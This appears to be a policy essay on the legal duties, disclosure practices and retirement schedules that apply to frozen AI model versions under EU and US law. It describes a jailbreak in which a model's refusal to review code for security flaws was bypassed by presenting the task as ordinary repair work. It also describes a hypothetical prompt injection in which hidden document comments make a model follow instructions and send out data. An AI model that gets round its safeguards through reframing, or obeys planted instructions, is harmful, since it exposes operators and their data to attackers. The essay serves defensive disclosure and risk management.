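The firmest deadlines apply only after a serious incident, which is one that directly or indirectly leads to any of the listed harms. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* gives providers 15 days from learning of a serious incident to report it, ten days if someone has died, and two days for a widespread infringement or a serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Publishing a dangerous flaw in a model is not itself a serious incident, so the 15 days don't start until the flaw leads to such harm. Before then, the duty to correct the system applies, but it has no fixed deadline.

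After an incident, the provider must tell the authorities before altering the system in a way that could hide the cause. This could delay an urgent repair. The provider can largely avoid the problem by keeping an exact copy of the old system and its logs for the investigators.

### Does the exemption for older systems reward freezing?

Many systems will be exempt from these duties. Under the amended rule in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111*, a high-risk system already on the market when the high-risk rules start to apply falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The Act's bans, such as the one on some kinds of social scoring, still apply, and systems intended for public authorities must still comply by 2030.

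The exemption also covers copies sold later. The European Parliament and Council explained in July that it depends on when the first unit of a "type and model" went on the market. If a company sells one copy of a medical AI system in July 2028, it can still sell the same design in 2031 without meeting the high-risk rules. A buyer therefore needs to ask when the design first went on sale as well as when its own copy was delivered.

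The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* gives 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for older systems and 31 December 2030 as the deadline for public authorities. Neither date matches the amended article, so anyone checking the dates should use the amended law.

The exemption rewards vendors for freezing models. Suppose a vendor could replace a flawed model for €50,000 and expected this to prevent €100,000 in compensation claims. It would normally replace the model. But if the law treated the replacement as a new model, the vendor would lose the exemption and might have to spend another €250,000 on documents, tests and a conformity assessment. Leaving the flaw alone would then be cheaper, and customers would keep using the more dangerous version.

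Lawmakers included the exemption to provide legal certainty, time to adapt and continuity for people who already use the systems, according to a recital in the original Act reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. If the rules had applied to every existing system on the same day, some hospitals might have had to switch off useful software while they waited for an assessor. The EU postponed the high-risk rules in 2026 because the technical standards were late.

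These are good reasons to spare old systems a full assessment at the start, but much weaker reasons to excuse the provider from reporting a death or warning customers about a flaw, since neither requires rebuilding anything.

The strength of the incentive depends on which repairs count as a significant change. According to the same recital, the term means much the same as "substantial modification", which the Act also uses to decide when a system needs a new assessment.

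### Which repairs make a system new?

A substantial modification is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first conformity assessment and that affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. The modified system counts as a new system and needs a new assessment. If a deployer or another company makes the change, it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

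CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) examines which updates the rule might cover. CERRE, the Centre on Regulation in Europe, is a think tank whose members include technology companies, and Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported or contributed to the project. CERRE wants the rule to exclude routine updates, which would suit those companies, but the paper also describes the hard cases in detail.

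In one of them, a vendor replaces the general-purpose model inside a recruitment system with a newer version, which noticeably changes the system's predictions. CERRE thinks the answer depends on whether such a swap was anticipated in the original assessment. That gives providers a reason to describe future changes broadly in the first assessment, much as an official can approve some types of change in advance.

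Repairs outside the model's weights can raise the same question. CERRE suggests that the Commission's guidance should list the kinds of change that might affect compliance, and gives examples including new system prompts, different input or output filters, and changed safety thresholds. An integrator that adds a filter to block a jailbreak doesn't change the weights, but may still have modified the system in the legal sense.

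The Blue Guide, the EU's general guide to product rules, has a more sensible test. It treats a change as substantial if it takes the product beyond the original risk assessment by creating a new hazard or raising the level of risk. By this test, a filter that only blocks attacks would normally count as maintenance, but one that also blocked many urgent medical questions might not. A new model would often need a new assessment because it can introduce new faults along with the repair. The Blue Guide does not require repeating tests of parts that the change can't affect.

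But the AI Act's own definition of substantial modification depends on whether a change "affects" compliance, and an improvement affects it too. An exempt system may also never have had a conformity assessment under the Act, in which case its provider can't show that the assessment anticipated a repair. As of June 2026, the Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. It could remove much of the incentive to leave flaws unrepaired by stating that a repair that only reduces risk does not end the exemption.

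Information can also get lost when the provider changes. The original provider must cooperate with the new one and supply necessary information, unless it clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. CERRE found no direct duty on the new provider to tell the original one about the modification, so an original provider that later discovers a flaw may not know that a modified copy exists.

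### Developers of general-purpose models

The company that trained the model gets no such exemption for freezing it. Developers that released a general-purpose model before 2 August 2025 must comply by 2 August 2027, even if they never change it.

A developer's basic duties are mostly to keep technical documentation up to date and explain the model's capabilities and limits to integrators. If the model has "systemic risk", the developer must also evaluate it, reduce serious risks, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. The Act presumes this risk if training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, a threshold the leading models exceed.

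None of this requires a developer to repair a particular snapshot. The Act doesn't specify how long a developer must keep testing a version after its successor is released, or require the developer to warn every hospital that uses the old one. A careful developer would describe a new jailbreak in the documentation it gives integrators, because the jailbreak changes what they need to know about the model's limits. It is unclear whether the law requires this for a version the developer no longer sells.

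An operator that trains the model further can become the provider of a new general-purpose model, but only if the change is large. As a rough threshold, the Commission's 2025 guidelines suggest further training that uses more than a third of the original training computation. A hospital that trains a small adapter will use far less, but it could still become the provider of a modified high-risk system, because that rule depends on the effect of the change rather than the amount of computation.

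### Security updates and product liability

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, comes closer to requiring support for old versions. It applies to products with digital elements, including software. From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must handle vulnerabilities and supply security updates for a support period of at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

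Like the AI Act, this law exempts older products until someone substantially modifies them. But its reporting duties, which began on 11 September 2026, also cover older products, so manufacturers must report dangers even in products they don't have to redesign. When a manufacturer learns that attackers are exploiting a vulnerability, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must also inform users.

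It is less clear how far the Cyber Resilience Act applies to AI models. A model sold for customers to install probably counts as software under the act. The act generally doesn't cover a pinned snapshot that customers reach only through an online service, unless the snapshot supports a product that the act covers. A jailbreak could count as a vulnerability if an attacker can use it to steal data or misuse a tool, but getting medical facts wrong without any attack is a different kind of fault. The act excludes medical devices because they have their own rules.

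The new Product Liability Directive sets rules for compensation after harm. It covers products that go on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless.

A manufacturer can normally defend itself by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product went on sale. The directive removes this defence if the defect comes from a missing update that was necessary for safety and within the manufacturer's control. The manufacturer also can't defend itself by arguing that nobody knew about the flaw at the time of sale if the flaw became discoverable while the product was still under its control.

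Suppose a vendor sells a system in 2027, researchers publish a flaw in its model in 2029, and the flaw injures a patient four months later. If the vendor could have sent an update but didn't, it can't escape liability by pointing out that the system met every standard in 2027. Its position is much stronger if it sent the update and the hospital failed to install it. The directive doesn't order anyone to produce updates, but it exposes vendors that withhold them to more liability.

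The directive mentions AI systems but not standalone models. A model inside a product is probably a component, though, and its developer may also be liable. Systems on the market before the deadline remain under a 1985 directive that has no rule about missing updates, so people injured by the oldest frozen versions will often have the weakest claims.

### Defence and national security

The AI Act exempts systems supplied or used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", according to the text on ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws. The exemption applies whether a ministry or a private company does the work. The Cyber Resilience Act similarly exempts products developed exclusively for defence or national security.

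The word "exclusively" limits the exemption. If a defence ministry and a civilian hospital use the same frozen model, the hospital's system stays under the Act, and so does the developer of the commercial model. A European ministry can benefit indirectly from the warnings and tests that civilian law requires, but it has no right to them under the Act, so it has to put that right in its contract.

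### Warnings and state laws in the United States

American law has no general equivalent of the AI Act's monitoring duties, but many states recognise a duty to warn customers about a danger that the seller discovers after the sale. Under the Restatement (Third) of Torts, a summary of the law that many courts consult, the duty applies when a reasonable seller would have sent a warning. The seller must have known, or had reason to know, of a substantial risk. It must also have been able to identify customers who were probably unaware of the risk and could act on a warning. Finally, the risk must have been serious enough to justify the effort of warning them.

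A frozen model with known customers fits this test well. Suppose 500 institutions use an old version and warning all of them costs the developer $10,000. If each warning has a one-in-a-thousand chance of preventing a $500,000 injury, the warnings prevent $250,000 of harm on average. The case is weaker for downloaded weights, because the developer may not know who uses them. The duty to warn is also narrower than a duty to repair. The Restatement doesn't generally require a recall unless the government orders one or the seller has promised one.

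Some states do not recognise the duty, others limit it, and courts haven't settled whether every language model is a "product". An injured person can also sue for negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) describes a 1932 case about a tugboat without a working radio receiver. Most tugboats didn't carry one, but the court still found the owner at fault because a radio was cheap compared with the cargo it could have saved. AI developers therefore can't assume that ignoring old versions is acceptable just because their competitors do it.

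Kierans and colleagues argue that courts could also use voluntary standards, such as NIST's framework for managing AI risks, to judge what reasonable care requires. They compare AI with cybersecurity, where they see a developer's duty to patch as part of the basis for liability. Courts don't have to accept their argument about how AI should be treated.

A developer's own publications may show what it knew. Business Law Today's *Show Me Your System Cards* describes *Raine v. OpenAI*, a California lawsuit by the parents of a 16-year-old who died by suicide. The parents cite OpenAI's system cards to show that the company knew of the risk, and OpenAI cites them to show that it tested the model and added safeguards. The case had not reached trial when the article appeared.

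The system card of a new model could be the most damaging document for the version it succeeds. If a developer reports that the new model misbehaves a tenth as often as the old one, it has documented a fault in a model that some customers still use. Business Law Today warns that a company that documents a risk without responding to it invites a failure-to-warn claim. It adds that companies that build products on a model may be expected to know what its system card contains. Developers could respond by publishing fewer comparisons, but that would make everyone less safe. Sending the comparison to customers who still have the old version would be better protection.

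State laws on advanced AI put more weight on new releases than on versions already in use. California's SB 53, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework, as well as a report whenever they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. If an old version becomes easier to jailbreak, that alone does not require a new report. The duty to report critical safety incidents within 15 days can apply to an old model, but it covers extreme events, such as a catastrophe or a dangerous loss of control. A model leaving warnings out of medical summaries would almost certainly not qualify. Each violation can carry a penalty of up to $1 million.

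New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 after agreeing with legislators to bring it closer to California's SB 53. The version announced then would require large developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, beginning on 1 January 2027. The faster deadline would help if a frozen model were involved in a major incident. Neither law was written to make developers repair every old version.

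### A hospital with a flaw in year three

Suppose that in January 2027 an EU hospital starts using a system that reads referral letters and ranks patients by urgency. The vendor built the system on a pinned snapshot of a large language model, and the hospital's copy was the first it sold. The system is a medical device that needs an outside assessment, so it would be high-risk under the AI Act. In June 2029, researchers show that the model often misses warning signs near the end of long letters. The hospital plans to keep the system until January 2031.

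The AI Act's high-risk rules for medical devices start in August 2028, but this system was already on the market and its design hasn't changed. So in June 2029 it is exempt from the Act's duties on monitoring, correction and incident reports. If the vendor had first sold it in September 2028, all those duties would apply.

| | First sold in January 2027 | First sold in September 2028 |
|---|---|---|
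| Model developer | Keeps documentation current; evaluates and reduces serious risks if the model has systemic risk | The same |
| Vendor | Acts under medical device law | Also corrects, withdraws, disables or recalls the system and informs the hospital under the AI Act |
| Hospital | Follows medical device and patient safety rules | Also monitors the system, keeps logs and suspends use if it is dangerous, under the AI Act |

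The vendor of the older system still has to act, because EU medical device law separately requires manufacturers to monitor their products, correct dangerous ones and notify users. Under that law, an incident that could have caused serious harm but didn't may also be reportable. For medical devices, the AI Act requires incident reports only for breaches of fundamental rights, while deaths and injuries are reported under medical device law. No comparable safety law would apply to a recruitment firm with an exempt system.

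The hospital should act without waiting for the vendor. From the day it learns of the flaw, it can have staff read every long letter themselves, which needs no new software and doesn't alter the system's design. The vendor could then split long letters into shorter parts before the model reads them. This might solve the problem, but it could also make the model miss connections between the parts, so the vendor would have to test it. Among other questions, the Commission needs to settle in its guidelines whether such a change would end the exemption.

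If the hospital replaces the snapshot with a newer model on its own, it may become the provider of a new high-risk system. It would then need a conformity assessment and information that only the vendor or developer has. The vendor is better placed to make the replacement and has a financial reason to do so. Because the vendor sold the system after 9 December 2026, an injured patient can cite its failure to supply a necessary update, if it could have supplied one, in a claim against it under the new liability rules.

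From 2 August 2030, the vendor and the hospital must meet the high-risk rules if the system is intended for public authorities, even if nothing about the system has changed. The hospital would then have to make the system comply for its last five months or retire it early. A private hospital with the same software probably isn't a public authority, but a publicly owned hospital can't be certain whether it is one, because the Act doesn't define the term.

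Changes to other software in the hospital can make the problem worse. CERRE describes a chain of four medical AI systems in which one estimates a patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to set how readily it sounds an alarm afterwards. If the vendor of the first system recalibrates it, the alarm system may start to miss patients even though it has not itself been changed. The update may be lawful and may even make the first system more accurate. CERRE found it unclear how to divide responsibility between the vendors and the hospital that connected their products. Only the hospital can see the whole chain, so it should retest a frozen system whenever a connected system changes.

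## How should a flaw be disclosed when some users cannot patch?

A hospital can retest its frozen system, or stop using it for a risky task, only if somebody tells it about a new flaw. But a warning that reaches every such user will usually reach attackers too. Software companies handle this problem through coordinated disclosure, in which the person who finds a flaw tells those who can fix it before telling the public. This works best when a fix arrives within months and users can install it. A fix for a frozen model may not arrive in that time, and users may be unable to install it if it does.

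### Coordinated disclosure in software

The finder first reports the flaw privately to the company or volunteers who maintain the software. The maintainers confirm the flaw, release a patch, and then publish an advisory that names the affected versions and the version with the fix. If they do nothing, the finder publishes the details after a fixed period, commonly 90 days according to *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how AI is changing the search for software flaws. The delay protects users while the maintainers work, and the deadline stops a company from leaving a report unaddressed indefinitely.

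If a flaw affects several companies, a coordinator can contact all of them. The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has done this since 1988.

Companies tend to use most of the time they get. The Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to vendors, allows them 120 days. In a sample of 1,417 of its advisories, Lbath and colleagues found that the median time from report to release was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026.

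Delaying disclosure is safe only if nobody else finds the flaw in the meantime. The review cites an estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7 per cent of secretly held flaws each year, or about 1.4 per cent in 90 days. AI tools may be making that estimate out of date. In October 2026 three parties reported the same flaw in PHP, a programming language, within six weeks, and attackers tried to exploit it before the agreed period of secrecy ended. Linux maintainers now ask people to treat any bug found with a language model as already public.

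Many software users are still unprotected when the details of a flaw become public. In large organisations, a patch for desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines. The patch also helps attackers, who can compare the old code with the new to find the flaw. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview used public patches to write working attacks on browsers within hours.

### What changes when the flaw is in a model

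One jailbreak may work on models from many developers, so the finder may need to contact many companies. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026) estimate in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* that filling in the forms to report one flaw to a dozen organisations could take a day or more. There is little evidence that developers pass such reports on to their competitors, so a finder who gives up after the first form may leave the other companies' customers exposed.

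A complete fix may also be impossible. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), a proposal from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, explains that no model generalises perfectly from its training examples. A software advisory can usually list the fixed version, but for a model the most useful figure may be the share of attacks that still succeed after the repair.

Publishing a flaw in a frozen version may never become safe. If flaws in the version are rediscovered at the same rate as software flaws, the chance that someone else finds a secret one is about 16 per cent over three years. The rate for jailbreaks is probably much higher, since programs can now search for them automatically. If it were 50 per cent a year, the chance would be 16 per cent in the first 90 days and 88 per cent over three years. Secrecy can give an operator enough time to install a filter,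 but it can't protect a version that stays in service for years.

### Proposals for reporting flaws

People who find a flaw often don't know where to report it, and the reporting forms may omit details that matter to users of a frozen version. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 reporting systems run by AI developers, security bodies and incident databases. Only three accepted anonymous reports. The forms had between seven and 53 fields, but most identified the model only by name. Developers told the researchers that they also need to know the version and how the user reached it, such as through a website or another company's product.

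The group built a free tool, also called FLARE-AI. It has six required questions, with up to 30 in all, and prepares one report for many developers, coordinators and databases. When it opened in July 2026, only a few organisations had agreed to receive reports directly. Carnegie Mellon University says CERT/CC will review the reports it gets, will arrange disclosure with developers and integrators where needed, and can issue public notices for users. An operator with an old version would probably depend on such a notice, because the tool doesn't send reports to operators.

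The tool accepts any flaw that lets a system violate a policy on safety, security or other undesirable effects, even if no attacker is involved. For example, it would accept a report that a model leaves warnings out of medical summaries, which a programme limited to security flaws might reject. Longpre and colleagues based this broad scope partly on their own work from 2025.

The same group has argued for legal protection for researchers who test AI systems in good faith. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) explain why researchers may need it in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. Trying to get harmful answers out of a model breaks the developer's usage policy, and many promises not to pursue security researchers exclude jailbreaks. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent the company now called SpaceXAI a jailbreak that had produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and received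 only an automatic reply.

Legal protection for researchers shouldn't cover attacks on a ministry's live system, since they can learn as much from a copy of the model. But outsiders may lose access to an old version when the developer stops selling it. The developer could keep a test copy open to vetted researchers for as long as any customer uses that version.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearinghouse that would receive jailbreaks, grade them and notify every affected developer and government body at once. The finder could publish after a limited period of secrecy. The clearinghouse would also publish how long each developer took to fix its models. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers, so he knows the problem well but also has a professional interest in outside testing.

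CNAS would give a similar job to two US government bodies, the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the National Security Agency. They would reproduce each reported jailbreak, try it on other developers' models, assess its severity and decide what to make public. They could handle classified evidence, which a private clearinghouse might be unable to do. But the NSA also breaks into foreign systems, so it might want to keep a useful jailbreak secret. Someone outside the agency should be able to challenge a decision to withhold a warning.

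### Publish now, publish later or tell only some users

A finder who publishes a working jailbreak right away reaches everyone, including agencies that downloaded the weights without the developer's knowledge. Operators can then test their own systems, and a slow developer comes under pressure to act. But attackers get the jailbreak on the same day and may only have to copy and paste it. A security officer on a closed network might need several days just to bring the notice inside, and attackers can move faster than that. Software flaws that enter the US government's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities within 90 days of publication typically do so after two to five days.

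A researcher who finds a flaw could publish a warning now and the attack method later. Operators would learn which versions are affected and what to do, while attackers would get only a hint. If the method is due to be published after 90 days, a cloud provider will probably have updated its filters by then, but a ministry with a frozen version may have done nothing. Publishing the method would expose the ministry to attack. Waiting until the last copy is out of service would let one slow ministry delay publication for years and keep other developers from learning from the attack.

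Restricted notice goes only to developers, hosts and operators who have proved their identity. It suits defence departments, but someone has to decide who receives it, and anyone left out stays exposed without knowing. It also lets a developer hide its inaction. OpenAI and Anthropic pay for jailbreaks related to chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, but participants must sign confidentiality agreements. Anthropic's agreement forbids them to disclose even resolved jailbreaks without the company's consent. It is unclear whether a participant may tell a second developer whose model has the same flaw.

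Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks in Fable 5 is more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, tell other affected companies, and publish after agreeing the timing with Anthropic.

For frozen versions, the best policy is probably to give restricted notice for a short period, then warn the public, and publish the full details later. The warning and the protective measures should become public within days or weeks, because some users have no other way to hear of them. The exact text of the attack can stay secret much longer, since an operator can take a protective measure such as removing a tool without seeing that text. An independent coordinator should decide how long, and each extension should expire unless the coordinator renews it, because the developer could otherwise use its slowest customer as an excuse to keep an embarrassing flaw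 secret.

### The Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Within days, Amazon researchers found a way round Fable 5's safeguards. The security expert Katie Moussouris, who read their report at Anthropic's request, describes their method in Luta Security's *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*. The researchers gave the model open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. Fable 5 refused to review the code for security problems, but it cooperated when they presented the task as ordinary repair work. They turned its output into scripts for testing the repairs, in several steps and partly by hand.

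Amazon reportedly told Anthropic first, according to Hellard in *Anthropic suspends Fable and Mythos systems*. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, also spoke to US officials. Officials then decided to restrict the model, and President Trump approved the decision soon afterwards, according to the Washington Examiner's *Amazon researchers used Anthropic AI to find cybersecurity weaknesses*, which cites the Wall Street Journal.

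Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) records that the Commerce Department's order arrived at 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June. The order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from using both models. According to ClearanceJobs, the company had less than two hours to comply. It couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The US government had never before used export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

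The administration and Anthropic disagreed about how serious the jailbreak was. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick feared military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia could deploy the models. The administration called the source of the jailbreak report a "highly credible trusted partner". Anthropic replied that the order gave no specific details and that the jailbreak was narrow. In the demonstration it had seen, Fable 5 found a few minor, already known flaws that other public models could find without a jailbreak. A credible partner can report a minor problem, so both descriptions could be true.

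Moussouris argued that the researchers had asked for legitimate defensive work, and that the behaviour "cannot meaningfully be fixed" without making the model worse at repairing code. She and other security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. As far as she knew, she was the only outside expert who had read the report, so her co-signers had to rely on their general knowledge of such work.

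On 26 June the department let approved organisations use Mythos 5 again but kept its restrictions on Fable 5 (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). It lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. DW reports that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to look for security risks and deal with them proactively. *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) called the result a fragile truce.

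By then Anthropic had found that models less capable than Fable 5, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. The Amazon report also contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tested could produce it, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5. This is fairly strong evidence that the jailbreak gave attackers little they couldn't get elsewhere, although Anthropic ran the comparison itself and wanted its product back on sale.

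The filter that Anthropic added before the relaunch partly bears out Moussouris's warning, because it flagged more ordinary coding requests.

### Grading a jailbreak

The government and Anthropic had no agreed scale for comparing their views. After the suspension, Anthropic published a draft Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale, on which it had worked with partners including Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale runs from CJS-0, for information only, to CJS-4, critical, and each level is several times more serious than the one below. Assessors score four things:

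- how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools
- how many different tasks or targets it works on
- how little effort it takes to turn it into an attack
- how easily an attacker can obtain it

The total sets a minimum level, which assessors can raise but not lower. If the jailbreak lets an attacker do nothing more than existing tools allow, assessors stop there and assign CJS-0. The Amazon jailbreak would get that grade if weaker models really could do everything in the report. Anthropic drafted the scale just after a dispute in which this rule would have helped it, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave warn that developers have a reason to understate severity. The rule is sensible, but someone other than the developer should apply it. A neutral laboratory could probably have tested the Amazon prompts on several public models within days and given both sides the results.

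A jailbreak's grade can also fall with time. In Anthropic's example, someone jailbreaks a model to find the software flaw Log4Shell. This would have been serious in December 2021, when the example assumes no other tool could find the flaw. Today the grade would be CJS-0, because every scanner detects it. Hacking advice that a frozen model is supposed to refuse therefore tends to matter less each year, as attackers can get better help elsewhere.

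This doesn't apply to hidden instructions in documents. An attacker could use them to make a ministry's model send out its archive without learning anything new about hacking, so that jailbreak could score zero on the draft scale. CNAS proposes similar scores and adds one for whether a jailbreak works on long tasks that a model does by itself. That would help, but CNAS also measures danger mainly by what the model produces.

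An operator therefore needs a second severity grade, based on what an attacker could reach or falsify in that operator's system. The same flaw could be critical for an agent with access to e-mail and minor for a model that reads only the operator's manuals. Anthropic's draft helps here because it allows assessors to raise the level if a jailbreak has no near-term remedy. A flaw that a cloud provider can block in a day could meet that condition on a closed network with no working filter.

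### Naming the affected version

An operator can act on an advisory only if it can tell whether its version is affected. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined whether outsiders can connect a model in service with the safety tests its developer published. They scored nine providers that sell access to their own models and seven hosts that serve models to customers, using public documents and ordinary customer access.

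| What the nine providers do | Number |
|---|---|
| Give version or date identifiers | 9 |
| Publish safety figures | 7 |
| Document how to fix a snapshot | 5 |
| Publish which snapshot each alias points to | 2 |
| Name the exact snapshot they evaluated | 1, in part |
| Let outsiders match the served model to its evaluation | 0 |

Anthropic partly identified the model snapshot it evaluated. Its report on Claude Opus 4.7 states that the tests used the final released version, but some of its dangerous-capability figures are the highest results from several internal versions.

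An advisory can be unclear if it uses a different model name from the one customers request. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 uses the name "gpt-5-thinking" for one of the models, while customers can request a snapshot called "gpt-5-2025-08-07". A customer who reads that "gpt-5-thinking" has a flaw can't be sure whether the warning covers the snapshot in its contract. Aliases cause a similar problem. The name "deepseek-chat" referred to a succession of models in ten documented releases over 19 months, so an advisory that uses an alias also has to give dates.

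A jailbreak could also fail on one host and work on another. Microsoft's Azure service, for example, adds filters by default that OpenAI's own service doesn't have. Only one of the seven hosts, Together AI, published the numerical precision at which it ran each model. Another host, Replicate, identifies each deployment by a cryptographic hash, so other companies could do the same.

One researcher did all the scoring, and a co-author checked the evidence for each score. The study measured what companies disclose, so it doesn't show that any of them secretly swapped a model. It also didn't cover closed networks or downloaded weights. Operators in those settings may be better off because they can compute the file's hash themselves, but this helps only if the advisory gives the hash of the affected file.

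Customers who check for themselves may face legal trouble. Six of the nine providers have terms that restrict benchmarking or contain broader bans on competitive use that could discourage it. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for good-faith testing, perhaps on condition that testers explain their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the provider.

### Reports into and out of an enclave

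If an attacker uses a new jailbreak only against a defence ministry's closed network, the developer may never hear of it. The ministry's rules may forbid it to share logs that contain secret documents or reveal what it uses the model for. The developer, in turn, may be unable to give the ministry the details of an attack because it has promised a researcher not to pass them on.

A developer and the users of its model may each have only part of the evidence. Suppose the developer learns that hidden text makes the model leave facts out of summaries in 30 per cent of laboratory tests. A ministry using the model has noticed five strange summaries in a month and assumed they were ordinary errors. If the two shared what they knew, they might recognise an attack.

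A government body with the right clearances could act as an intermediary between the ministry and the developer. It would take the five documents from the ministry, reproduce the fault with harmless documents on a stored copy of the model version, and send the developer only the harmless documents and the failure rate. The developer could then test its other versions and send back a filter. The joint CAISI and NSA process that CNAS proposes could do this if it also accepted reports from operators.

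Anthropic has promised to notify the US government quickly of significant jailbreaks and to share its new safeguards for testing. This can help warnings reach the enclave if the officials who receive them know who still runs the old version. The promise does not include a way for the ministry's incidents to be reported back to the developer.

Even from a harmless test document, the developer can learn that somebody in government uses that version and has had trouble with it. The intermediary can hide the source by combining reports from several agencies and sending them once a month. But if attackers are already using the flaw, a month is too long to wait, and the ministry should accept the small loss of secrecy because other institutions may be under attack in the same way.

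### A sample advisory

Suppose a developer called Alder sells a language model called Alder 3. In August 2027, a researcher finds that the model follows instructions hidden in a document's comments. Alder tests two snapshots on 200 such documents each. The February snapshot follows the hidden instructions in 62 of them, and the June snapshot does so in nine. Alder's advisory could look like this.

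| Item | What the advisory tells users |
|---|---|
| Affected | Snapshot alder-3-2027-02-10 on all hosts and as a downloaded file, with the file's hash. The alias "alder-3" pointed to it from 10 February to 1 June 2027. |
| Less affected | Snapshot alder-3-2027-06-02. Attacks succeeded in 4.5 per cent of tests, compared with 31 per cent for the February snapshot. |
| Not tested | All versions of Alder 2. Treat them as affected. |
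| Effect | Anyone who can get a document in front of the model may be able to control what it does. The attacker needs no account. |
| Severity | Critical if the model can send data or change records. High if staff act on its summaries unchecked. Low if it reads only documents that the operator wrote. |
| Do today | Remove tools that send data or change records. |
| Do this week | Delete comments from documents before the model reads them. Check important summaries against the original. |
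| Remaining risk | With comments deleted, six of 200 attacks on the February snapshot still worked by hiding the text elsewhere. No complete fix exists for this snapshot. |
| Known attacks | None so far. Search stored documents for comments that address the model. |

The "not tested" line matters because a user whose version is missing from an advisory may assume that it is safe. The figure for remaining risk is uncertain, since six successes in 200 tests are consistent with a true rate of about 1 to 6 per cent. It could also understate the risk, because real attackers would choose the hiding places that still work.

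Alder and an independent coordinator could release the information in stages.

| Day | Who hears | What they receive |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Alder and the coordinator | The researcher's full report, with working examples |
| 3 | Known operators, integrators, hosts and a cleared government contact | Affected versions, severity and protective measures |
| 3 | Other developers | Working examples, so that they can test their own models |
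| 5 | Verified operators who ask | Harmless test documents that show whether their protection works |
| 10 | The public | The advisory |
| 30 | The coordinator | Operators' replies on which measures they have installed |
| 90 | The public | A general account of how the attack works |

The known operators get a week's head start, which should be enough to remove a tool even on a closed network. Agencies that downloaded the weights wait until day 10 unless they have registered with Alder, so they have good reason to register. If institutions still use the February snapshot on day 90, the coordinator keeps the working examples secret and reconsiders every 90 days.

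Some events should bring the dates forward. If Alder learns of a real attack, it should publish the advisory the same day. Legally required incident reports keep their own deadlines. If a second researcher independently reports the flaw on day 20, the coordinator should assume attackers may know about it too. Keeping the general method secret until day 90 would then do little good, and publishing it would help operators search their logs.

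Alder should also number and date each edition of the advisory. If attackers later find a method that works even when comments are deleted, operators who relied on deleting them will wrongly believe they are protected. Alder should contact these operators directly, using the replies from day 30, because they may have stopped checking the public page.

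## When should a frozen version be withdrawn, and how long does removal take?

An advisory can help operators manage a flaw for a while, but every version has to be withdrawn eventually. Commercial providers retire old models on published schedules, usually to free capacity for new ones. An institution that controls its own copy has to choose the date itself, and then remove a tool that its staff may rely on.

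### What providers promise before they retire a model

Anthropic's *Model deprecations* divides a model's life into four stages. An "active" model is fully supported, a "legacy" model gets no more updates, a "deprecated" model has a retirement date, and requests to a "retired" model fail. Customers get at least 60 days' notice before Anthropic retires a publicly released model. The notice was about six months for retirements announced in the first half of 2025, but it has been 60 to 62 days for every one announced since December 2025.

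Anthropic also gives the earliest date it might retire each current model, usually a year after release. For Mythos 5 that date is 9 June 2027. If approval took 377 days from release, as long as Amazon's security component had waited, it would come 12 days after that date. That would be a serious problem for a customer with a pinned snapshot on Anthropic's own service, but a copy in an enclave would keep running. The 60-day promise may not cover Claude Gov, because Anthropic has never released it publicly.

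For models launched on Bedrock, Amazon's cloud platform for AI models, before 7 September 2026, AWS's *Model lifecycle (Legacy)* guarantees at least 12 months of availability and at least six months' notice to customers. The developer may raise the price in the second half of the notice period. AWS's *Model lifecycle* covers newer models and sets a notice period of six months for most of them and 45 days for the rest. OpenAI's terms apply instead to GPT-6.1 Sol and include exceptions for safety or compliance.

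None of these terms commits a provider to repairing a safety flaw, even while a model is listed as "active". Anthropic doesn't define what "fully supported" includes, and an exception for safety presumably lets OpenAI withdraw a model sooner.

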